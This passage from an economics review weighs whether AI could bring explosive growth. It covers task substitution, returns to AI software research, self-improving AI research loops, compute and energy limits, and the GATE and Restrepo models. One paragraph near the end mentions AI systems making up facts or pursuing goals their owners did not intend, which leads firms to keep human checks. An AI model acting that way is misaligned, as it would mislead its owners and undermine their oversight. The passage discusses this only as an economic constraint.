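Coey, responding to a pre-March 2026 draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, argues that nothing about their model is particularly "AI". A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Coey suggests several changes, most of which would speed up automation and leave σ unchanged.

One way to change the model is to let inventors choose what to work on. The model assumes that new ideas make machines better at every task by the same percentage, but firms have the strongest reason to improve whatever most limits their output. In the example with half of all tasks automated and a tenfold rise in machine labour at σ = 0.3, the human tasks account for 99.5 percent of costs. Making those tasks 1 percent more productive is worth about 215 times as much as making the machines 1 percent better. Firms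 should therefore invest heavily in automating them, though that investment may not succeed. Nursing and teaching have been growing more expensive for generations, and nobody has found a way to automate them, even though doing so could have made the inventor very rich.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a kind of labour that firms can buy with investment. The output of each task would become

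y = m K + h L + d D

where D is the stock of digital workers and d is how productive each one is at that task. In the equation, D behaves exactly like another type of machine. What would change the forecast is the assumption that d is high at tasks where m is low, which is to say that AI can already do, or will soon do, much of what older machines could not. Whether that is true of nursing or electrical repairs is the original question again.

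A third suggestion is that people and machines do many tasks together, so better machines might make people more productive even at the tasks that limit output. The study of GitHub developers supports this, since interactive agents helped at stages where people still do the work. It also suggests a limit to the gain, because with a σ of 0.25, even unlimited machine output raises output at the next human stage by only 59 percent.

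Coey's remaining doubts are about how ideas are produced. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If this lowered β from 3 to 2, the feedback strength in the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode instead of levelling off. Jones and Tonetti's model also has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, so AI cannot improve itself faster than everything else improves. Coey has not built a model with these changes and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

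Bayesian Investor makes a more radical objection, that σ will stop mattering. On this view, a few tasks such as caring for people with dementia may resist automation, but industry can expand without them, and after about 2030 the scarce inputs will be more like energy.

A task that machines cannot do slows the growth of machines only if making machines requires that task. If no people were needed to mine ore, build power plants and assemble robots, the number of robots could keep multiplying even if nurses became scarcer. Total output might still grow more slowly than the number of robots, because people would spend a growing share of their income on nursing. Factory output could therefore grow explosively while consumption grew at a moderate rate.

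The claim that σ would stop mattering is too strong. If energy became the scarce input, the effect would depend on how easily other inputs could replace it, which is another elasticity of substitution. But energy supply, unlike human labour, can grow through investment.

The evidence so far on the pace of automation is mixed. Charles Jones uses driverless cars as an example of how gradual such a transformation can be, noting that more than 20 years have passed since the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes without any human review rose from 11 to 32 percent. Even if that rise took all 28 months of the study, the ratio of human-reviewed to other changes fell by about 44 percent a year, which is faster than the 38 percent in the example. But this was one task, in an industry where machines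 can read all of the work, at a company unusually eager to automate it.

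## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, and AI systems already do a good part of that work. The technological feedback loop in the model by Davidson and colleagues, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, therefore already operates to some extent. Such feedback is common. For example, faster computers have long helped engineers design faster computers. Whether the loop causes acceleration depends on its strength, and published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Even if AI software improved ever faster, economic growth might not accelerate, because output depends on much besides software.

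### The returns to software research

When machines do all software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if the returns to software research, r_S, are above 1. To estimate r_S, economists pick a fixed achievement, such as a certain score on an image recognition test, and record how much computing the best program needed for it in each year. A program that needs half as much is twice as efficient. As long as efficiency grows at a steady rate, the idea production function gives

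r_S = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year. If research effort also grew 2.5-fold a year, r_S was 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds an estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including those by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and by Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

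| Software | r_S | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly the running of trained language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above 1. Estimates elsewhere vary even more. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, quotes Epoch AI figures of 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem solvers.

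These figures mostly describe how efficiently software can do things it could already do. Research also gives AI systems new abilities, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but a shortage of computing for experiments is a reason to lower it. After adjusting for both, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The value of 1 that Davidson and colleagues use in their model of partial automation is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but it is also the threshold that determines whether AI research can speed itself up.

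Much of the uncertainty about r_S comes from how the growth of research effort is measured, even when the estimate of efficiency growth stays the same. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by growth in laboratory staff of 0.86, both in continuously compounded rates, to get an r_S of 1.07. If computing for experiments also counts as research effort, the growth rate of effort rises to about 1.15 and r_S falls to 0.8. If effort instead means all research and engineering staff in the sector, whose number grows by only about 23 percent a year, r_S is above 4.

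Efficiency growth is just as hard to estimate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a 2.6-fold gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If the largest training runs stopped growing, much of this progress might stop as well. Past gains would then be a poor guide to what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

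Cunningham and colleagues take this problem seriously but offer another explanation. Companies building ever larger models had much more reason to look for improvements that work at large scale than for other kinds. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might search for different improvements, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

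AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing. If machines did the researchers' work, laboratories could have almost unlimited researcher time but would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when progress would accelerate despite this limit, which depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing for experiments.

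| σ | Software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r_S is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r_S times researchers' share of research effort is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very demanding. If it held, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The middle condition is also strict. If researchers contribute a third of research effort and computing contributes the rest, r_S must be above 3.

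To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and computing prices from the rental rates of AI chips. They then looked at how much computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(computing per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing)

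The result was σ = 2.58, which would mean researchers can easily make up for scarce computing, for instance by designing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that experiments must be nearly as large as the best current models to be informative, so when the best model takes ten times as much computing to train, a useful experiment does too. They therefore add the amount of computing used for training to the equation, and estimate σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

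The two versions give opposite answers because one prices companies' computing purchases per unit of computing, and the other prices the same purchases per experiment at the scale of the best models. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if it could replace researchers. But each experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if experiments were essential.

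The second result is weaker than its small statistical error suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing for training. As a result, training computing appears on both sides of their second equation and cancels out. The estimate then depends on whether companies had more or fewer employees when wages were high relative to computing prices, at a given level of training, which is little evidence of how many experiments they needed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing changed over time.

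The first result also depends on how the paper calculates prices. With a different adjustment for computing costs, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the estimates as qualitatively similar, but a different condition for acceleration applies when σ is below 1. With data from 2020 onwards only, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

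Even a σ below 1 could allow a large temporary surge. Suppose salaries are a third of research costs, roughly their share in one estimate of the cost of developing leading models. Unlimited free researchers would then multiply research effort by 1.05 at σ = 0.1, by 1.5 at σ = 0.5, and by 27 at σ = 0.89. These limits would rise if AI systems became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, since the same chips would then yield more useful results.

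### From algorithms to capabilities and back

The value of r_S describes what would happen after machines had taken over software research. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure the feedback as it works today, with people still doing much of the research. In this feedback loop, better algorithms let companies train more capable AI systems on the same chips, and those systems make research more productive, which leads to still better algorithms.

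They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Across past models, using 2.7 times as much computing for training went with a score about 6.5 points higher. They assume that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient has the same effect, because either change lets a company get further with its chips. Progress then keeps accelerating, with the number of people and chips fixed, if

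r_S × 6.5 × u > 1

where u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the index.

Cunningham and colleagues set r_S to 1 because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Gaining one more point takes algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient (1/6.5), and with r_S at 1, finding them takes about 15 percent more research effort. The condition therefore holds if an extra point raises research effort by more than 15 percent, since each gain then adds more than enough effort to achieve the next one.

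To see how much a point has actually been worth, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the company's coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

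ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent a point. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56. Although that is too weak for an acceleration that sustains itself, it would more than double the long-run effect of any additional research effort, since 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3.

The 9 percent figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point. Staff are also only one part of research effort. If they account for a third of it and σ is 1, making them four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold, or 3 percent a point.

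But the effect of each point may have risen recently without the average over 16 points showing it. If AI had made staff only 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points, the last six would have added about 16 percent each, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

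The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. With the r_S of 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold drops from 15 to 8 percent, which the 9 percent estimate exceeds. With the r_S for chess programs, it rises to 19 percent. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than as evidence that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

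AI companies have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing they use to train new models, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask for a breakdown of research spending into staff, data, experiments and the running of AI systems that help with research. No public data exist on the last of these. Companies could test whether experiments are the bottleneck by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing. They could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both, which would be much cheaper.

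### What AI companies report about their own research

Some companies have begun to publish measures of how much AI contributes to their research. In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which covers its work on developing models. According to Tadepalli, the company divides this work into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic reports that the share of the work that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

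Also in September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Such a system could save a great deal of staff time, but under OpenAI's definition people still choose what to study. If that choice is a weak link in research, a large supply of interns speeds up progress by much less than in proportion to their number.

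The other figures in this table come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Work on developing models that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in early to mid-2026 as in 2024 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from using Claude | About 4-fold | Anthropic staff judging themselves |
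| Research decisions in which AI did better than people | 50% with models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of research computing that runs AI for internal coding | Rose 100-fold in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | Technical workers judging themselves, in a METR survey |
| Making the training of a small language model faster | Gains level off after a few thousand dollars of spending | Measured by METR |

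All but the last row are company statements or people's judgements of their own work. They agree on the direction, but most measure inputs or activity. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure of progress, because Demirer and colleagues found that AI coding tools raise the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows the company finds AI useful enough to give it scarce chips. It also means research effort may have grown much faster than staff numbers, which would lower r_S unless algorithms improved faster too.

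METR's experiment comes closest to measuring research output. It had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people have long competed to train faster. Contributors to that effort estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their returns fell quickly, and they made hardly any more progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer agents may keep making progress for longer. Still, the experiment suggests that AI systems can use up the easy improvements and then get stuck, in which case running more copies for longer would not let AI research keep speeding itself up.

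The companies' own tests suggest that their models are similarly uneven. Leading models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. An AI system can try many solutions and keep the best when a task has a clear score, but much of research gives no such score until long after someone has chosen what to work on.

### Why cheaper AI may not be enough

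The usual models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a few strong ones. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks it cannot yet do, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 between them.

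In his model, AI progress has two effects. Efficiency determines how much work a given stock of chips can do on the tasks AI has learned, and capability determines how many tasks those are. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back research. If only capability improves, the same amount of machine work spreads over more and more tasks. A software explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

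efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

The first is the same r_S that others have estimated. The second is new as a condition for a software explosion, but it follows the same logic as Davidson and colleagues' condition on the speed of automation when σ is below 1. Full automation is not necessary at any particular date, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

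Nobody had data on the human share of AI research tasks over time, so Tadepalli inferred its decline from METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work it could not yet do. He attributed 46 percent of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing. With σ = 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold, while the efficiency returns are only 1.07.

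When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations, and knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together.

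The capability result may be less secure than it looks. The 60 percent figure depends on only 15 test tasks that take people longer than four hours. Including tasks that take more than one hour would make the capability returns about 1.4. The test tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike most research.

Anthropic's index provides a rough check. If AI can do all the work that Claude leads and none of the rest, the human share fell from about 99 to 74 percent in six months, a continuously compounded rate of 0.6 a year. If 46 percent of that decline came from better software, as in Tadepalli's calculation, the capability returns would be about 0.8 instead of 3.45. This evidence is inconclusive because it covers only six months and comes from a company rating itself, and automation may now be speeding up. But it gives some reason to doubt that efficiency is the only likely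 obstacle.

The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied would apply in addition to both conditions. In the other direction, it does not allow for AI systems that choose research directions better than any person could, except as a gain in efficiency on that task. It also does not cover full automation of AI research, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

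### Whether faster AI research would reach the economy

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities from broad ones, and think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Faster progress in AI research could remain confined to them, since the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them at a similar rate. That could become harder if other kinds of work need data that nobody has collected. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while messier fields hardly changed.

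The loop could also stall within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could only double. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until another part holds it back.

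A spurt of this kind could look like the start of an explosion. Ord warns that we generally can't tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as machines replaced slower human work, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. Researchers can redesign the software around a model within seconds, but better methods for training a model take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

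An explosion in a measure of AI capability need not cause one in output. METR's time horizon, for example, would become infinite if an AI system did the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. Ord points out that such a system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity.

So far, firms outside the AI industry report little effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These answers reflect how firms have used AI more than what much better systems could do, but they give no sign that the rapid progress inside AI companies has already spread to other firms.

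The broader economy could still strengthen the loop by paying for more computing. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.56, the loops through money have to contribute another 0.44 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Nobody has estimated the strength of these money loops for today's AI industry. They can begin within a single company, whose revenue pays for chips long before AI has a visible effect on GDP. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50 percent that progress would accelerate through software alone, 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and 90 percent if AI and robots also build them. These rough judgements assume that machines do all the work of improving AI and that nobody tries to slow them down.

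AI companies currently rely mostly on funding from investors who expect later revenue. That revenue depends largely on broad capabilities. If AI systems improved only at AI research, customers would have little reason to pay much more for them, and the money for more chips could run out before the loop became strong enough.

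## How compute, energy, equipment and adoption limit the speed

Once machines can do a job, somebody still has to build enough of them, power them and put them to work. So economists who agree about σ and the returns to research can still disagree about how fast growth will accelerate, because chips, power plants and robots might multiply quickly or slowly.

### How long machines take to replace themselves

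In a fully automated economy whose technology stays fixed, output grows as fast as the stock of machines, buildings and other capital. The growth rate follows from the formula for the robot economy:

g = s × (Y/K) − δ

Suppose the economy invests 40 percent of its output (s) and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year (δ).

| Yearly output relative to the capital stock (Y/K) | Time to produce goods worth the whole stock | Growth |
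|---|---|---|
| About ¼, as in the world today | 4 years | 5% |
| ⅓ | 3 years | 8% |
| 0.875 | 14 months | 30% |
| 2 | 6 months | 75% |

The middle column shows how long machines would take to replace themselves if they made nothing else. This time sets the speed of growth. At this investment rate, growth becomes explosive if the time falls from four years to less than fourteen months, even if technology never improves.

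Cheap machine labour would shorten the time an economy takes to produce output equal to its capital stock, because a workshop that runs day and night makes more with the same tools. The size of the effect depends on the price of a machine worker. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on a model discussed below, puts world output at $110 trillion, the capital stock at $450 trillion and the workforce at 3.6 billion. With these figures and a capital exponent of 0.35, annual output is a third of the capital stock if a machine that does an average worker's job costs about $29,000, and twice the stock if it costs about $1,800. Explosive growth requires a price below about $6,500. That limit could be higher for machines that matched American workers, since those workers produce more. At the same investment rate, it is about $40,000 under the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu derived from US figures.

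### A model that chooses its own investment

The calculation above takes the investment rate as given. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model calculates that rate from AI's expected earnings. The model has three parts.

- **Computing.** Money buys chips, better chip designs and better software. About 30 percent of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Adding chips quickly costs disproportionately more, partly because a new chip factory takes around two years to build.
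- **Automation.** Beyond a threshold, each tenfold increase in the computing used for training adds the same share of tasks to those AI can do, until it can do all of them. The rest of the computing runs "digital workers" on those tasks.
- **Production.** Digital and human workers combine with ordinary capital to make goods. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6, and technology outside AI stays constant.

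An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital. The planner tries to make people as well off as possible over all future years, counting next year's well-being about 5 percent less than this year's. People worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year for work that AI might eventually do, so the planner gives up much consumption now to reach full automation sooner.

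The model also makes it expensive to add ordinary capital quickly, which would slow an explosion but not prevent it. If the economy spends an amount equal to its whole capital stock on new capital in a year, the stock grows by only 73 percent before wear, and the other 27 percent is lost. (The paper says around 70 percent is lost, which seems to reverse the two figures.) In the table above, these costs would reduce growth of 75 percent to 56 percent, but growth of 8 percent only to 7.5 percent.

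The launch post for Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reported in March that automation raised growth in the model to between 2 and 20 times the usual 3 percent. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gave more detail in June.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Growth of world output |
|---|---|
| 30%, standard settings | Over 20% |
| 50–70%, standard settings | Over 30% |
| 40%, with three obstacles added | 12% |

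Growth becomes explosive around the point of full automation even when AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose a task never move to another. Potlogea and Ho conclude that weak links slow growth less than they had expected.

Growth of 20 percent with only 30 percent of tasks automated is consistent with the argument about weak links. If machine labour on those tasks were unlimited and the workers moved to the remaining ones, effective labour would rise 2.5-fold at GATE's σ and 1.7-fold at the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. A 2.5-fold rise is about 20 percent a year if it happens within five years, but less than 2 percent a year if it takes fifty. So GATE's growth is fast mainly because the automated share rises quickly, as the planner can automate more tasks by using more computing.

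That assumption also leads to the model's oddest result, which is that the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment. Uncertainty and uncaptured benefits together lower the planner's spending only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it and that investors may see something the model leaves out.

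The model's omissions seem to be the better explanation. Epoch AI calls the enormous initial investment unrealistic and links it to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. A real investor would have to pay for that equipment and would not know in advance how much compute full automation requires. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the model's standard forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

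GATE also omits some things that would raise growth. In the model, AI never improves technology in general, and software can't improve explosively unless the whole economy grows absurdly fast. Other simulations of very capable AI give much lower growth than GATE. RAND, an American research institute, compared AI that can completely replace workers with AI that only assists them, and found that replacement added 3.8 percentage points to annual growth on average. That is a small fraction of the growth in GATE, even though RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the possible economic benefits.

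### When output depends on computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) examines what happens once AI can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is necessary for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing becomes more plentiful, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

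In the long run, output then rises in a straight line with computing and labour. In its simplest form, the result is

Y = B × (C + κL)

where C is the amount of computing, L is the number of workers, κ is the computing needed to do one worker's job, and B is a constant. A worker earns what κ units of computing would earn, because an employer could use either. When computing far exceeds κL, doubling it doubles output.

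Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, or about one for every 36 human workers. The table starts from that ratio and assumes that computing doubles every year while the number of human workers stays constant.

| Year | Computing relative to human work (C/κL) | Output growth over the next year | Labour's share of income |
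|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 28 | 97% | 3% |

In Restrepo's model, computing grows at a constant rate, but output hardly responds until machines do about as much work as people. Eventually output grows almost as fast as computing. If computing grew by 20 percent a year instead of doubling, output growth would approach 20 percent and never become explosive. The result therefore shows that computing would limit growth, but not how fast that growth would be.

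Incomplete automation also doesn't hold back growth here, unlike in the weak-link models, where the tasks left to people limit everything else. Much of today's work may never be automated because it matters too little for growth. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that computing may go to more critical work instead, such as reducing threats to human survival. If so, the share of all tasks that machines do could stay well below 100 percent while growth accelerated. A measure that counts every task equally, as Jones and Tonetti's does, would not show that acceleration.

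In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, wages stop depending on how productive the rest of the economy is, and labour's share of income falls to zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining very capable AI by the work it can do, and summarise his result as growth becoming independent of human labour. But this definition assumes away the hardest part of the dispute. Nursing and electrical repairs require physical work as well as computing, so a shortage of robots could limit output long after computing became plentiful.

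### Land, energy and the time to build

Erdil and Besiroglu examined the main reasons growth might stay slow even with very capable AI. Some would cap output, while others would only spread the same gains over more years.

Land and energy are among the limits on how large output can get. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output per square kilometre of built-up land stayed constant, output could grow about 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, enough for 27 years of such growth, though a later passage in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper implies ten thousand times. They conclude that these ceilings are too high to prevent a period of explosive growth.

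Their reply shows that there is enough room, but growth could slow long before output reached the ceiling if good sites and cheap energy became scarce. GATE allows for this with an exponent on fixed resources, which is zero in the standard settings and can go up to 0.3. If machines multiply 100-fold in the economy that grows 75 percent a year, growth falls to 59 percent with an exponent of 0.05 and to 15 percent with an exponent of 0.3. The result depends heavily on how much future production will rely on land and minerals. Today's prices may be a poor guide to that because they are set in an economy short of labour.

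Even with plentiful sunlight, an economy needs time to build power plants and transmission lines. Erdil and Besiroglu use China as evidence of how fast a country can add equipment. China's economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest. They argue that explosive growth needs only twice that peak, and that AI would help with the building. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because China could import advanced machinery and copy methods that other countries had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

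Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of an unexpected bottleneck. Growth has accelerated about 30-fold since farming began, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another before growth accelerates tenfold. They lower this figure after looking at particular resources, and think scarce inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. An estimate based on one past bottleneck can't support much confidence either way.

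Heat and the time chips need to exchange data also limit computing. GATE caps computing at what the most efficient possible chips could do with 1 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Given the estimate of the brain's computing speed that Erdil and Besiroglu use, that would be enough for almost two million digital workers per human worker, so heat is not a near-term limit. Data exchange is a more immediate limit. The GATE paper cites a finding by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that this could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. If full automation needed larger runs, more chips alone would not be enough.

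### Physical work

Language models may automate office work within years while robots take many decades to learn the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the more convincing objections to explosive growth. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year, compared with 30 percent if the same rise took 35 years.

They doubt that the process could take 80 years. In the studies they cite, the largest plausible gap between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything is a factor of 10^10 in training compute. With more chips, better chips and better software, they expect developers to cross even that gap within 30 to 40 years. But robots may lack data more than compute. Language models learn from text that people have already written, while somebody still has to collect the experience of handling objects that robots need. The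 GATE paper acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of data, and that this omission matters most for physical work.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that slow automation could eventually produce very fast growth. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the original set of tasks each year, with σ at 0.5 and enough machines for every task they can do. Output then quadruples each time the share of tasks left to humans halves.

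| Human share of tasks | Years this takes | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 50% | 50 | 3% |
| From 20% to 10% | 10 | 15% |
| From 10% to 5% | 5 | 32% |

The acceleration comes from assuming that the last tasks take no longer to automate than the first. If machines instead took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, each halving of those tasks would take equally long and growth would stay constant, as in the weak-link model of Aghion and colleagues. Physical work makes it doubtful that the last tasks will be automated as quickly as the first, since they may come last because they are the hardest.

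### Regulation and reluctance

Governments could restrict large training runs, prevent AI companies from using copyrighted data, or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that countries doing so would give up enormous wealth and possibly military power, so they expect controls to resemble those on nuclear weapons, which slowed proliferation but didn't stop it. Controls on training would also become harder to enforce as training came to need less computing. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a training run that requires a conspicuous data centre today would need 180 to 10,000 times less computing in ten years.

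They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself as a historical parallel. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. From the 1780s, smugglers often got both out anyway, and by the 1840s England had given up. This is good evidence that a country can't easily stop others from copying a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, as a rule that doctors or judges must be human would do. Such a rule wouldn't need worldwide surveillance, and the professions it protected would have strong reasons to defend it.

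Firms may also limit their use of AI even where no law requires it. If AI systems keep making up facts or pursuing goals their owners did not intend, companies will want people to check important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu treat these checks as tasks that machines can't do. If people keep 25 percent of tasks and σ is one third, even unlimited machine labour raises output only eightfold. Growth would be explosive only if the whole gain arrived within about eight years. They consider both values pessimistic, but accept that unreliable AI makes the 25 percent figure more plausible.

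Customers' preference for human workers can have the same effect. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond points out that machines already pour coffee well, but coffee shops in Washington still pay baristas more than $17 an hour because customers can afford human service. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such preferences to keep 5 to 10 percent of tasks from being automated. If σ is 0.7, which they think is realistic for consumers, output could still rise at least 2,000-fold. If σ is 0.3, the rise would be limited to between 27-fold and 72-fold.

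| Limit | Effect on output | What would make it stop explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Land and energy | Ceiling | Becoming scarce before output has grown much |
| Building chips, plants and robots | Delay | Capital growing less than 30% a year |
| Physical work | Delay, or a ceiling if machines never learn it | Spreading the gains over many decades |
| Regulation | Delay, or a ceiling if rules reserve tasks for people permanently | Lasting decades in the largest economies |
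| Unreliable AI and preference for people | Ceiling while people keep the tasks | A large human share together with a low σ |

Only a ceiling limits how rich people could eventually become, but a delay can prevent explosive growth just as effectively. A 100-fold rise in output, for example, amounts to only about 10 percent a year if it takes 50 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think each obstacle is unlikely to stop explosive growth by itself, but they don't simply multiply the probabilities, because the obstacles share causes. A low σ would make unreliable AI, human preferences and slow robotics all more serious obstacles.

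### What AI can do and what firms use it for

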